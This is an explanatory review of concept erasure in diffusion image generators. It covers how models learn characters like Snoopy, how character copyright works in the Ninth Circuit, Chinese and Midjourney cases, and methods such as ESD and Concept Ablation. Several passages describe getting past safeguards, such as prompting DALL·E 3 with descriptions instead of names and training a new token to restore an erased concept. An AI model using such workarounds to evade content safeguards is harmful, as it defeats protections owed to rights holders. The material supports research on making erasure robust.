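# Erasing copyrighted characters from diffusion image generators: what counts as successful removal and how it is checked

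## How an image generator comes to know a character, and what erasure asks of it

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly gathered from the web, that include copyrighted cartoon and game characters. The trained model will often draw such a character when a user names it. In concept erasure, researchers try to remove only that ability, by changing the trained model or the way it runs so that it no longer draws a chosen character, the target.

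Suppose a rights holder wants Snoopy, the white beagle from the comic strip *Peanuts*, removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. The model's users still want to generate dogs, other cartoon characters, and comic-strip drawings of cats. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran roughly this test in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. They erased Snoopy, then checked Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu, whose names are closest to his in the model's text vocabulary, along with "dog" and, as an unrelated control, "legislator". They put each word into 80 sentence templates and generated ten pictures per template. One of the older methods they ran for comparison left Mickey badly deformed. After another, prompting the model for graffiti of a dog produced a dog that no longer looked like graffiti.

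### From noise to a picture

The training procedure is simple to describe. Take a picture $x_0$ and its caption, pick a random moment $t$ on a scale from clean to fully scrambled, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so a small $t$ leaves the picture almost intact and a large one leaves almost nothing of it. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture, the value of $t$ and an encoded caption $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the average squared error of that guess:

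$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The training objective contains no list of characters. But the word "Snoopy" in a caption helps predict what lies under the noise (black ears, white muzzle, a large round nose), so weights that use the word give a lower loss. Training on many such pictures gradually builds the connection between the name and the character's appearance.

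To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. Newer models usually learn to predict a velocity instead. As Yu and Lu (2026) describe in *CAST*, training mixes the picture $x_0$ and noise $x_1$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. They apply this method to FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, two of the strongest open models. Much of the erasure literature still uses the older noise-predicting models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

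A second network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Tokens influence one another inside the encoder, so information about a name spreads to the vectors of other tokens. *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that even the end-of-text marker and the blank padding after it carry information about layout and meaning. Replacing only the vector for "Snoopy" can therefore leave information about the character in the other vectors.

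From the encoder the vectors pass into the image network through layers called cross-attention. Every location in the half-finished picture produces a query $Q$, every token produces a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A location whose query matches the key for "Snoopy" takes in a large share of the "Snoopy" value, and the drawing there shifts accordingly. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe these layers as a gateway to the prompt. The other layers help to form a car whether or not the word "car" appears. When they altered only the cross-attention to remove Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared where a prompt named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. When they altered the other layers instead,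 traces of Van Gogh went missing from other artists' styles as well. This suggests that an edit can cut the link between a name and a look while leaving much of the look in place, which matters a good deal for characters that users can describe without naming.

Stable Diffusion also relies on classifier-free guidance. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

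$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The bracketed term is roughly the direction in which the prompt pushes the image. Reversing its sign gives a direction away from Snoopy, which several erasure methods use as their starting point.

Diffusion models form images in a fairly fixed order, starting with the layout. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) shows this by changing one word of the prompt partway through generation. When the prompt switched from two balls on a street to mugs after the early steps, the model produced mugs in the same layout and against the same background as the balls. A third word, introduced near the end, changed only the texture. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) similarly found that random disturbances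 change the content more often when they come early than when they come late. Features that form early are also hard to change later. In an example from *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025), the prompt asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat "at midday", but a night sky and a moon were already present in the first steps.

Yu and Lu measured the timing in current models by estimating the finished picture at every step and checking how well it matched the prompt. The match rose steeply at first, then levelled off about 11% of the way through the process for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. An edit that acts only after that point is probably repainting a figure that already has Snoopy's outline, while one that acts from the first step may rearrange the whole scene.

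### Why there is no stored Snoopy to delete

A diffusion model learns a character from many different pictures. The training data contain Snoopy asleep on his kennel, Snoopy dancing and Snoopy as a plush toy, all captioned with his name, and training reinforces whatever those pictures have in common. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang et al., 2024) compares characters to general concepts, which can appear in many poses, sizes and variations. Diffusion models also sometimes memorise a single training picture and reproduce it almost exactly, but techniques for catching such copies are hard to apply to characters because their appearance varies so much.

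Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures a model needs before it recognisably imitates a person or an art style, as opposed to copying one image. For sets of 400 names, they counted how often each occurred in the training data and looked for the count at which the likeness of the generated pictures jumped. The jump came at 112 pictures for classical art styles and 364 for celebrities on Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, and at 185 and 527 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They did not test characters. A simple figure that always looks the same might well need fewer pictures, but even a threshold in the hundreds is low for a character as famous as Snoopy.

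A case in the same study shows why it is hard to remove a concept by deleting its training pictures. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that spelling, well below the threshold, yet the model drew a much better likeness of her than of other celebrities with similar counts. Another 12,177 pictures carried the spelling "Thandie", and the text encoder represents the two names almost identically. A caption search for "Thandiwe" alone would have missed nearly all of these. It would also have returned irrelevant pictures, since on average only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mention a person or style actually show it. Gandikota and colleagues note more generally that a concept may come from a "large and unknown subset" of the training data.

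Even with a perfect list, somebody would have to train the model again. Gandikota and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, took 150,000 GPU-hours. Recent open models such as Qwen-Image and Hunyuan-Image used billions of pictures, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes a model designed to be inexpensive, still reports about 209 million. *i1* (2026) finds that cutting the number of different training pictures from 88.1 million to 4.4 million, and repeating them more often, lowered performance only slightly. So a model could presumably do without every picture of Snoopy and show no visible harm elsewhere. The expense is in retraining, which would have to be done again for the next rights holder's request.

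### The alternatives, and the start of the field

Filtering the data before training is the most direct alternative to erasure, but the trained model can still produce what the filter was meant to remove. Gandikota and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 417 from the filtered 2.0. Blocking prompts takes much less work, but users can get around it. In tests by He and colleagues, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused requests that named Mario but drew him from the words "videogame, plumber". Rewriting the prompt automatically did not solve the problem either, because their simulation of DALL·E's rewriting step removed the name but kept the bushy moustache, red cap and blue overalls. Output screening, where a classifier checks the finished picture, needs a good detector for every character, and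 users of an open model can switch it off, as they did with Stable Diffusion's first safety filter. Commercial services combine several of these layers and still produce protected characters. A Russian-language trade report from October 2026, Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, describes a test by VN.ai, a startup whose business is checking AI output for infringement. All 15 generators tested drew protected characters at least once without being given the name.

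Erasure is meant to take little computation and, if it changes the weights, to carry over to every copy of the model. Some methods instead intervene during generation, but anyone who runs the model at home can remove these as easily as a filter. The field dates from March 2023, when two groups published methods for Stable Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues, at Northeastern University and MIT, needed only the name of the target, and tried to erase artists' styles, nudity and whole classes of object. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) replaced a target with a broader concept, so that "Grumpy Cat" produced an ordinary cat. Its targets included the film characters Nemo and R2D2, and the method took about five minutes per concept. Kumari and colleagues had first tried training the model to do badly on pictures of the target, but this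 spoiled closely related concepts too.

### Three demands

Removing Snoopy successfully means that he stops appearing, that everything else stays as it was, and that he does not come back.

A low rate of appearance after erasure means little unless it is compared with the rate from the unedited model. Li and colleagues collected 80 animation characters that diffusion models can draw reliably and prompted the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for them. Their automatic detector, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, found the character in 66.9% of the pictures, so by its count about a third of the output lacked the target before any erasure. The choice of prompts matters too, because a model's failure to draw Snoopy from his name is weak evidence of erasure if it still draws him from a description.

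Erasure must also preserve everything else the model can draw, since removing a character is trivial on its own. A model that draws only grey squares never draws Snoopy. In practice, the two goals conflict. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, the method of Gandikota and colleagues removed Snoopy most thoroughly but also damaged Mickey the most. Another method, Selective Amnesia, changed Mickey less than half as much by the test's measure but left far more of Snoopy.

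The claims that erasure is permanent have held up worst. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not get around their erasure even with access to the weights. Attacks since then have recovered supposedly erased concepts from that method and its contemporaries. In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) give a small demonstration. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained a new input token against the edited model without changing its weights, and the concept was back by step 300. Ordinary further training can also bring a concept back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses the term "erasure persistence" for whether suppression survives further fine-tuning, and observes that this has received limited attention in existing methods. Resistance to attack also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues note that STEREO, a method that withstood the attacks of its day,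 had nearly twice the FID (Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how far one set of pictures differs from another) of the less robust methods.

### Why characters are harder than broad categories

Much erasure research has targeted nudity, where the model can draw the same person clothed instead. Some characters also have a usable replacement. Grumpy Cat can become a cat, and "dog" is an adequate substitute for Snoopy. It is much less clear what a model should draw in place of SpongeBob, because a sponge would make a very different picture and "cartoon character" is too broad. Li and colleagues argue that each character is so distinctive that finding a synonym or parent category is laborious and sometimes impossible, and that a vague or distant substitute tends to leave the erasure incomplete or contaminate the rest of the scene.

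Preserving the rest of the scene also matters more when removing a character than when removing pornography. A service can reasonably refuse to make a pornographic picture at all. But if someone asks for Snoopy on a beach at sunset in watercolour, only Snoopy is a problem, and the service would normally want to provide everything else.

Nguyen and colleagues call characters, celebrities and individual breeds "narrow concepts", and argue that these are also hard to erase because they lie so close to things the model must keep. Their example is DUO, which trains on pairs of original and edited pictures. It removes nudity robustly but struggles with narrow concepts, because editing "Grumpy Cat" to "cat" does not produce two clearly different kinds of picture to learn from.

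Lyu and colleagues measured how much erasing Snoopy changes a model's pictures of other concepts. For each concept, they computed the FID between pictures from the unedited and edited models, where a higher score means a larger change. After erasure by the method of Gandikota and colleagues, the FID was 129 for Mickey, 114 for SpongeBob and 72 for Pikachu, against 55 for "legislator" and 46 for "dog". FID is not strictly comparable between concepts, but the ordering suggests that the model represents Snoopy as closer to other cartoon characters than to dogs. Lyu and colleagues' own method changed all the concepts much less, but it still changed Mickey (28) more than dogs (10). With the method of Kumari and colleagues, dogs changed more (96) than SpongeBob (79). That method overwrites the target with a broader concept, presumably "dog" for Snoopy, so some of the change in dogs may come from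 using "dog" as the substitute.

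## What has to disappear: copyright in characters and the test of recognisability

Most requests to erase a character rest on copyright, and copyright in a character covers more than copyright in a single picture. A new drawing of Snoopy on a surfboard may infringe even if it matches nothing his creator, Charles Schulz, drew. The US Copyright Act does not list characters among the things it covers, but judges have developed protection for them case by case. The version that matters most to the film studios comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.

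### When a character has its own copyright

Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile, copying the cars from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and sold them for about $90,000 each. DC Comics sued. Towle replied, among other things, that copyright did not cover the car. Judge Sandra Ikuta, in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), drew a three-part test from the earlier cases. A character in a comic book, television programme or film qualifies for copyright if:

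1. It has "physical as well as conceptual qualities". Drawn and filmed characters normally do, while one that exists only in prose may not.
2. It is "sufficiently delineated" for people to recognise it as the same character whenever it appears. It needs consistent, identifiable traits, but its appearance may change.
3. It is "especially distinctive" and contains "some unique elements of expression". A stock figure, such as a magician in standard magician's clothes, does not qualify.

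The Batmobile passed the test. Towle pointed out that it had not always looked like a bat: in a 1988 comic it was an armoured tank, and in the 1989 film it could shed its body and become a narrow "Batmissile". Ikuta compared these to costume changes, like James Bond swapping his swimming trunks for a tuxedo. She gave consistent traits more weight than a consistent look, and cited an earlier case about Eleanor, a car that thieves try to steal in two versions of the same film. The car was a yellow Mustang in one version and a silver Shelby in the other, but it mattered more to the judges that every attempt to steal it went wrong.

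An erasure target is hard to specify when a character is protected partly for his habits, because a still picture shows looks and hardly any habits. The traits that earned James Bond protection include marksmanship, cold-bloodedness and a preference in martinis. A generated picture of a man in a dinner jacket holding a pistol shows very little of that, and viewers might recognise him as Bond or only as a spy. Snoopy and Pikachu are easier to specify because they look much the same every time, which is probably one reason erasure researchers like to use them.

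To win a case, the owner of a protected character must also show that the defendant copied it and that the result is substantially similar to the protected expression. The Ninth Circuit normally assesses similarity in two stages. The first compares specific elements objectively, leaving out anything unprotected. In the second, a jury considers whether an ordinary observer would find the overall impression similar. Towle had admitted copying the cars, so the court skipped the comparison. In a case about a generated picture, much of the argument is likely to be about this comparison.

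Towle also argued that he had copied only the television and film cars, which other companies had made under licence, and not the comics. The court rejected this because someone who copies a licensed version also infringes the original, to the extent that the copied material came from it. By the same reasoning, it probably matters little whether a model trained on pictures from the web learned Snoopy's features from Schulz's strips or from photographs of plush toys.

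Copyright does not protect ideas or general styles. Anyone may draw a beagle with a rich fantasy life or a plumber who rescues princesses, or use thick ink outlines and flat colour. Copyright does not ordinarily cover names either, although Ikuta counted the Batmobile's "highly recognizable name" towards its distinctiveness. Trademark law can protect names separately, and Towle also lost the trademark claim because he had advertised his replicas as Batmobiles.

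The rule on names matters for erasure because copyright covers the drawing. If an edited model no longer generates Snoopy from the word "Snoopy" but still does so from a description, the owner could still sue over the pictures.

### Sag's "Snoopy problem"

How much similarity it takes to infringe copyright depends on the kind of work. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag points out that a few overlapping notes can infringe a song and a recognisable sketch can infringe a character, while literary works require much closer copying. He calls the case of characters the "Snoopy problem". He argues that the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a generative model is to reproduce what is protected.

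A character's copyright covers the features that stay the same from one picture to the next, and training reinforces those same features. When a network learns the word "Snoopy", it learns roughly the "consistent, identifiable" traits that Ikuta describes. Copyright in a photograph, by contrast, covers particulars such as the angle, the light and the arrangement of the figures, which a model seldom retains from any one picture.

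Sag illustrated the difference with Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. When he described a 1936 Salvador Dalí painting to both, he got pictures that clearly imitated Dalí, but none looked much like the painting. When he asked for Snoopy lying on a red doghouse with Christmas lights, both drew him recognisably, though no picture matched any original Sag could find. These were a few chosen examples, not a measurement, but they are consistent with the tests in the previous section, where models readily drew characters from their names.

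He also regards character copyright as a kind of legal shortcut. Formally, the owner still holds copyright in strips, films and drawings. When the character is treated as a unit, the owner doesn't have to identify which work the defendant copied, and a court can disregard everything else that differs between the owner's picture and the defendant's. An engineer therefore cannot satisfy the owner just by preventing the model from reproducing a list of known images.

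A model learns a drawing style much as it learns a character, from features that recur across many pictures. Copyright does not protect general style, so the same training pictures teach the model both a protected character and an unprotected style. The recurring features explain why models generate characters so easily, but not how to separate a character from its style.

### Which Mickey Mouse?

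A character's copyright expires in stages. *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that made Mickey Mouse famous, entered the US public domain at the start of 2024. The 1929 cartoons, in which he first wore white gloves, followed in 2025, and the 1930 cartoons in 2026. The Mickey of the late 1930s, with pupils and a rounder body, remains under copyright into the 2030s.

Later versions of a character do not extend the protection of earlier ones. In the Batmobile case, Ikuta restated the general rule that the copyright in a work based on an existing one covers only what the later creator added, and only if the addition is more than trivial. Disney therefore keeps copyright only in Mickey's pupils, his later proportions and whatever else it added in films that are still protected. Anyone may use his round black ears, long snout and two-button shorts.

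Suppose a user asks for Mickey steering a river boat in black and white, and the model returns the 1928 figure with the eyes from the 1939 design. Nearly everything in the picture is free to use. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the pupils alone amount to more than a trivial addition, and whether copying them makes the whole picture substantially similar to a protected cartoon.

Erasing "Mickey Mouse" by name removes both the later, copyrighted version and the earlier one, which is now in the public domain. An edit that matched the law would remove only the later Mickey and preserve the earlier one, which resembles him far more than any other character does. Current methods probably cannot do this, since even erasing Snoopy changed how the model drew Mickey in the test by Lyu and colleagues. A cautious company may be happy to remove too much, especially since Disney still holds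 trademarks in Mickey. But a researcher who counts every remaining Mickey as a failure is measuring something other than copyright infringement. The expiry dates also apply only in the United States, while people can download an open model almost anywhere.

### What a Chinese court ordered for Ultraman

On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court set out its own standard of adequate removal in a case about Ultraman, the giant hero of a Japanese television franchise. The case concerned a website that offered AI chat and image generation. According to the archive record of *SCLA v AI Company* (2024), the service responded to the character's name "or associated expressions" with pictures substantially similar to one or more versions of Ultraman. The court held the operator liable, possibly the first time any court had found a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement.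 Linklaters' *China: First AI output copyright infringement case* reports that the court found violations of the rights of reproduction and adaptation, so liability was not confined to exact copies.

The operator had already blocked some keywords by the time of the trial, but HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* describes how users could alter them slightly and still get Ultraman. The court therefore required the operator to ensure that users who enter prompts related to Ultraman, in normal use of the service, cannot generate pictures substantially similar to the Ultraman works in the case.

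The order sets no tolerated failure rate, whereas a research paper may count a removal as successful even if the target still appears in a few per cent of the pictures. "Normal use" presumably excludes elaborate attacks, such as when Nguyen and colleagues trained a new input token to bring back an erased concept. The word "related" is less clear. A prompt for a giant in a red and silver suit with a warning light on its chest describes Ultraman well without naming him, and a court could plausibly read the order as either covering or excluding that prompt.

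The court left the choice of technique fairly open. Trademark Lawyer Magazine's *Guangzhou court finds that generative AI infringes copyright* describes the required measure as keyword filtering. But HFG notes that the court also cited an article of China's generative AI rules that requires providers who discover illegal content to stop generating it and correct the problem by measures such as "model optimization training". That could easily include model editing. The standard concerns the pictures users receive, so an operator whose filter worked perfectly would meet it even if the model could still draw Ultraman.

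The claimant had also asked for Ultraman images to be removed from the training data, but the court declined, according to the NYS Science & Technology Law Center. The operator had connected its website to another company's model and had no training set of its own to clean. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a court would order a developer to do. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) stresses that the case was about outputs and did not address the use of copyrighted training data. The stakes were also small. The claimant sought 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, a reduction highlighted in Foerg's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* (2024).

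A separate Ultraman case in Hangzhou concerned LoRA models, small add-on files that teach an existing image model a new subject, which people had uploaded to an AI platform. The platform argued that it only provided a network service and had supplied neither training data nor prompts, but the first court found contributory infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, according to Hogan Lovells. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, discuss the two cases and a third from Shanghai in considering whether AI platforms can use the "safe harbour" that shields internet service providers. Erasing Ultraman from such a platform's base model would not be enough if a user could add him back with another LoRA.

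### The studios against Midjourney

No US court has yet set a comparable standard for an image generator. The case most likely to produce one began on 11 June 2025, when Disney and Universal filed their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) against Midjourney, whose subscription service turns prompts into pictures and videos. Warner Bros. sued separately, and the court has since combined the two cases. As Tushnet explains in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the studios allege that Midjourney infringed both by copying their characters in training and by distributing copies of them in the pictures and videos it delivers to subscribers.

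The studios also have a fallback argument in case Midjourney blames its subscribers for the infringing pictures. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they claim that Midjourney would still be liable because it can exclude copyrighted works from its training data and control its subscribers' prompts. Reliable erasure would presumably strengthen this argument, since it would be another measure Midjourney could have taken but did not.

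Midjourney (2025) filed its answer in August 2025 and requested a jury trial. Its main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Cartoon Brew reports that the company calls its training "highly transformative", denies being a vending machine for unauthorised copies, and stresses that the model generates each picture from scratch. The last point accurately describes how diffusion works, but it seems weaker as a defence of the output, since Towle also built his Batmobiles himself and was still found to infringe.

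The court has so far dealt mainly with evidence. In June 2026 Magistrate Judge Richlin refused most of Midjourney's request for documents about the studios' use of AI, which he considered irrelevant to its fair-use defence. He also let the studios withhold prompts they had tried on Midjourney but not used in their complaints, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (2026). The studios had agreed to identify the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints. In July Midjourney was still pressing for the material on the studios' AI use, as Grant reported in *Midjourney strikes back* (2026).

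The ruling on prompts affects how to read the complaints. The pictures in them show that Midjourney can draw well-known characters. But without the unsuccessful prompts, nobody outside the studios' legal teams can tell how many attempts each character took, and an erasure researcher would need that number as a baseline.

On 29 September 2026 the magistrate judge approved a protocol under which Midjourney must give the studios a complete copy of the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with captions and metadata. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out. The studios' experts will then be able to count how many pictures of a given character the training data contains, and check their captions, which outside researchers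 have never been able to do for Midjourney.

Midjourney has also asked the court to reject the contributory infringement claim, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors listed the motion as undecided as of mid-October. By then, the court had also not ruled on whether the pictures infringe, whether the training was fair use, or what Midjourney would have to change if it lost.

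In May 2026 a judge of the same federal court in California allowed a similar suit by the studios to proceed against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that near-perfect likenesses of famous characters amounted to direct and secondary infringement. Plausibility is a low bar at that stage, but the judge did not treat the absence of stored copies as decisive. In late October Midjourney sought permission to support OpenAI's fair-use argument in the lawsuits by authors and news publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A fair-use ruling there could influence the studios' case, though it would concern a company that trained on text and would not decide whether a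 picture of Darth Vader infringes.

### Recognition as a substitute

Because a jury cannot practically judge 10,000 generated pictures, erasure researchers ask whether a viewer, or a model used in place of one, would recognise the character. This is a sensible substitute, since Ikuta's test also refers to a character that people can recognise whenever it appears. But she used recognisability to decide whether the original deserves protection. Whether a particular copy infringes is a separate question that depends on what expression it took and on any defence. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* suggests that the studios may have to litigate each allegedly infringing output separately, because the outputs differ from the originals and from one another. A target proportion averages over these differences between outputs, including what each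 one took and any defence that applies to it.

A recognisable picture of a copyrighted character is lawful in many cases. Parody is the clearest example, since US courts accept that it can be fair use. A parody works only if the audience recognises what it is mocking, so a detector will flag every successful parody, including the lawful ones. But calling a work a parody does not make it lawful. In the 1970s a group of cartoonists published comics that placed Disney characters in a promiscuous, drug-taking counterculture, and the Ninth Circuit held that they had infringed. An erasure test might therefore count two pictures of Mickey smoking as failures, while a court might allow one and forbid the other.

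Whether an image infringes copyright also depends on permission. Disney agreed in December 2025 to license characters to OpenAI, as Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* recounts. An image of Mickey made under such a licence could be identical to one made without it, so a detector that analyses only the image could not tell them apart. The 1928 version of Mickey needs no licence in the United States, even though viewers recognise him at once.

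People can also recognise a character from features that nobody owns. A moustache, a cap and overalls are all ordinary, but a picture of a plumber with all three may remind viewers of Mario even if the face, colours and proportions are quite different. If the resemblance goes no further than the idea of a moustached plumber, the picture probably does not infringe. Training a model until its pictures remind nobody of Mario could also leave it unable to generate many ordinary plumbers.

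A detector can also miss a character that is still there, and this mistake is harder to notice because it looks like successful erasure. A detector can find only characters it has learned from its training data. In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, decided by a Shanghai district court in November 2025, the owner of the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens* complained about LoRA models that reproduced the series' character Medusa. A vision-language model trained mostly on English captions may well associate that name with the snake-haired woman of Greek myth, so it could answer "no" when asked whether a close copy of the Chinese character shows Medusa. A detector could also miss the hero of a little-read webcomic. Such a character can have full copyright protection, since the law requires distinctiveness and not fame, but its creator is less likely than Disney to have anyone checking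 for copies.

Viewers can fail to recognise even a famous character in a picture that still infringes copyright. After a partial erasure, a model might draw a dog with the wrong head but with Snoopy's exact body, posture and markings, lying on his red kennel. Many viewers shown only that picture might not name Snoopy. A court would compare it with the original strips and could find that it copied enough of their details to infringe. Recognition depends on what viewers remember of a character, so it is least reliable for the altered versions that an imperfect edit tends to produce.

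## How an edit replaces a character with something else

After an edit to remove Snoopy, a user who asks for Snoopy on a surfboard still gets a picture, which might show an ordinary dog, a toy, an empty stretch of sea, or a figure with Snoopy's outline and different markings. The replacement is called the anchor. Some erasure methods require the person applying them to name an anchor. In others, the formula determines the anchor, which is easy to overlook but still has a large effect on what the model draws.

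In the formulas below, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ for the weights that the edit changes. The prompt $c$ contains the target's name, and $a$ is the same prompt with the anchor in its place.

### Training away from the character

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a 2023 method by Gandikota and colleagues, needs no anchor. They started from the principle that the more likely a picture $x$ is to show the target, the less often the edited model should produce it.

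$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule expresses $P(c \mid x)$ through $P(x \mid c)$ and $P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to scale, the gradient of a log-probability, so the statement turns into a target for that prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

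In each training step, the model being edited first turns random noise into a half-finished picture of Snoopy. The frozen model predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without, and the difference gives the direction towards Snoopy. The program reverses this direction and adjusts $\theta$ to move the edited model's prediction for "Snoopy" closer to the result. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps per concept, with one picture in each step.

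Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the reversal. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the edit doesn't change the prediction for an empty prompt. With guidance of 7.5, the strength that Lyu and colleagues used in their tests, the name "Snoopy" now pushes the picture 7.5 units away from him at every step, instead of 7.5 units towards him as it did before the edit.

The formula doesn't favour any particular replacement for Snoopy. *All but One* (2023) observes that ESD tends to turn targets into completely unrelated things. When Lyu and colleagues used ESD to erase 20 Disney characters one after another, the pictures converged on a few nearly empty backgrounds. *CRCE* (2025) adds that the training objective contains only the target, so it does nothing to preserve related concepts.

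The name ESD also covers some quite different edits, and a result for one may not hold for another. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes only the other layers. Lyu and colleagues used ESD-u for characters. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x as a baseline, run for 200 steps at ten times the original learning rate.

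### Training towards a substitute

Kumari and colleagues' method, Concept Ablation, trains the model to replace a character with a concept that the user names, called the anchor. For Snoopy, they chose "dog".

They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the anchor, and the unedited model drew 1,000 pictures from them. Replacing "dog" with "Snoopy" in each prompt gave every picture a second caption. Training adds noise to a picture and compares the model's predictions under the two captions:

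$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, a)] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert\right]$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on the noise level, and "sg" (stop gradient) means that training treats the prediction for the dog caption as fixed. Given a noisy picture of a dog, the model learns to make the same prediction for "a photo of Snoopy" as for "a photo of a dog". When a user later types "Snoopy", the model should turn pure noise into a dog, as it would for the dog caption.

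In principle, the dog prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model. Kumari and colleagues instead took it from the network being edited, which saves memory but assumes that the network's predictions for dogs hardly change during training. To limit such changes, the method can also continue ordinary training on the dog pictures with their correct captions. This is especially useful when the target's name includes the anchor's, as "Grumpy Cat" includes "cat".

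A cruder version of the method trained the model on anchor pictures labelled with the target's name, using the usual noise-prediction loss. It learned more slowly and did visibly worse on Nemo. Another variant trained on pictures of the target instead of the anchor, and it preserved neighbouring concepts slightly less well when the target was a character or object.

A broad anchor also causes some problems. *All but One* reports that this loss affects nearby concepts too. This is plausible because Snoopy shares many features with other cartoon animals, and the training has no way to change those features only for him.

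### Adding a small adapter

Lyu and colleagues leave the original weights alone and add a small trained part to each layer. Their adapter, the SPM (short for semi-permeable membrane), changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to

$$y = Wx + (v_{reg}^\top x)\, v_{sig}$$

The layer adds the correction $v_{sig}$ scaled by the number $v_{reg}^\top x$, which should be large when the input $x$ carries the target and small otherwise. Together, the vectors for all layers add about 0.05% to the size of the model.

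To erase a character, they train the adapter until the prediction for the target matches

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, a) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, a)\big]$$

When the anchor is the empty prompt, as it is in nearly all the experiments, this target is the same as ESD's. Any advantage over ESD must therefore come from the adapter's form and from two measures that protect other concepts.

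Lyu and colleagues call one of these latent anchoring, although it has nothing to do with choosing a substitute. During training, the program also draws vectors for other concepts and penalises the adapter if it changes the model's predictions for them. The probability of drawing a concept vector $u$ depends on its cosine similarity to the target:

$$P(u) \propto \big(1 - |\cos(u, c)|\big)^{\alpha}$$

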